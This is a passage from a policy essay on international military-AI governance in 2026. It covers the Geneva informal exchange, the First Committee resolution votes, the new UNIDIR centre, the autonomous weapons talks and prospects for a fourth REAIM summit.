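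Privacy International's *Statement for Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that human rights law already binds states, in peace and in war, throughout the life of an AI system. A state therefore has these duties whether or not it signs the declaration, and signing doesn't fulfil them.

Some governments that did not sign the declaration, weak as it is, seem open to a treaty that might bind them. At talks on autonomous weapons in November 2026, nearly 100 countries backed negotiations on a legally binding ban, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). That is about twice the number that endorsed the declaration, so dozens of states not on Spain's list must have wanted something much stronger, at least for this class of weapons.

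### The Geneva exchange and the 2026 resolution

In June, governments had their first chance since A Coruña to discuss military AI at length, at an informal exchange that the General Assembly had arranged. They were to cover the secretary-general's report, proposals for new norms and possible next steps, and UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, was to write a factual summary for the First Committee. Klare reports that the United States did not attend.

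Many participants warned that AI shortens the time for human judgement and so makes escalation and civilian deaths more likely. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Participants reached no consensus on these proposals, and Russia's representative firmly opposed binding measures. They largely agreed that more talks would be useful, and the South Korean ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked states to prepare follow-up steps for the autumn.

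The exchange gave some support to Horowitz and Kahn, because a middle power was organising the next stage without American help. It also supported the worry about weak results, because three days of discussion produced only an agreement to keep talking.

On 30 October, the First Committee adopted a third resolution on military AI, again led by South Korea and the Netherlands. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that 171 states voted in favour, up from 163 in 2025 and 165 in 2024. The new text provides for a "structured dialogue" on the responsible military use of AI, which sounds closer to the Commission's permanent dialogue than three days of informal talks. The committee's vote is preliminary, and the full Assembly makes the final decision.

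At least 126 of those 171 states are not on Spain's list. Support for UN talks rose in the same year that support for REAIM fell, which is the best evidence against a general collapse of political will. But voting for a dialogue does not require a defence ministry to do anything. Governments may be willing to discuss military AI but less keen on recommendations about their own procurement, which would be consistent with both numbers.

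### A permanent centre in Geneva

On 17 June, the last day of the exchange, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security (UNIDIR, *A new home for AI governance*, 2026). The centre combines research with practical support for governments. Its Forum is open to governments, companies, academics and civil society, and UNIDIR presents it as a place to exchange views and build connections.

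This partly provides both the permanent dialogue and the expert network that the declaration left out, though how far is uncertain. ABC News reported that the institute's director, Robin Geiss, was vague about what a new forum on military AI would do when he introduced it in October.

Geiss also said that the centre had received money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. So Washington helped pay for a UN body on AI and security in the same year that it stayed away from the UN exchange. This suggests that the great powers have not abandoned the subject, though paying for research and discussion commits them to very little. It has mixed implications for Horowitz and Kahn's argument, since some of the capacity building they wanted REAIM to provide may now happen in Geneva, with great-power money.

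### The autonomous weapons talks

After a night of negotiation, 128 states at the November conference on autonomous weapons agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years. They left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the diluted result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Human Rights Watch called the outcome disappointing.

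The declaration's critics would value a binding instrument more than any number of REAIM signatures, so the decision to begin drafting is somewhat encouraging for them. The talks also showed how much the great powers can still weaken a text when they take part. In November, supporters of a ban kept the United States in the process but lost the commitment to binding rules. The declaration agreed in A Coruña kept the middle powers' detailed recommendations, but the United States did not sign it.

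The result could affect REAIM as well. Just Security had expected a full mandate to negotiate a treaty to remove the need for a separate General Assembly process on autonomous weapons. It expected anything less to bring loud calls for a treaty through the Assembly, and states would then be unlikely to accept a second formal process on military AI in general. They might merge the two subjects or give REAIM lower priority for a while. The November agreement falls between those cases, since states will draft something without having decided its legal force.

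### Plans for a fourth summit

RSIS wrote three weeks after the A Coruña summit that it had closed without any indication of another in 2027. It is unclear whether a country has since offered to host one. The first three summits were about 19 and 17 months apart, so a fourth at a similar interval would take place between July and September 2027.

RSIS thinks the choice of host for a fourth summit will be a crucial sign of how much political will the middle powers still have. It also thinks the summit may need to drop outcome documents and work on putting safeguards into practice. That would suit Horowitz and Kahn, and it would spare the hosts the embarrassment of another short list of signatories.

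A fourth summit would be less necessary if the UN dialogue grew into a single forum for governments, but GCSP expects the many separate initiatives and the reluctance of the great powers to make this difficult. Even then, REAIM would have the advantage of including companies and researchers alongside governments and armed forces, though the new UNIDIR forum now offers something similar.

### What signatories have done at home

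It is also unclear whether any signatory has carried out a recommendation because of the declaration. The declaration requires no progress reports, so there is no official record. If a defence ministry appointed a Chief Responsible AI Officer after February 2026 and cited paragraph 21 as the reason, that would be good evidence. An audit trail in a NATO army would be weaker evidence, since Spain's chief of defence staff already described traceability as mandatory within the alliance.

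Work is under way on the recommendations about industry. At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a voluntary framework for responsible companies, also meant to help governments with procurement (UNIDIR, 2026). In September, defence and foreign ministry officials met companies and academics in Stockholm to discuss how to build legal requirements into the design and purchase of military AI (SIPRI, 2026). SIPRI plans to turn this work into recommendations for states.

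Both projects are close to what the declaration invites states to do, but research institutes and UN offices organised them and might well have done so without the declaration. The projects are therefore not enough to support Horowitz and Kahn's case. The short list will look like a minor setback if, by the time a fourth summit is due, several of the 45 governments have changed how they test or buy military AI and are helping others to do the same.
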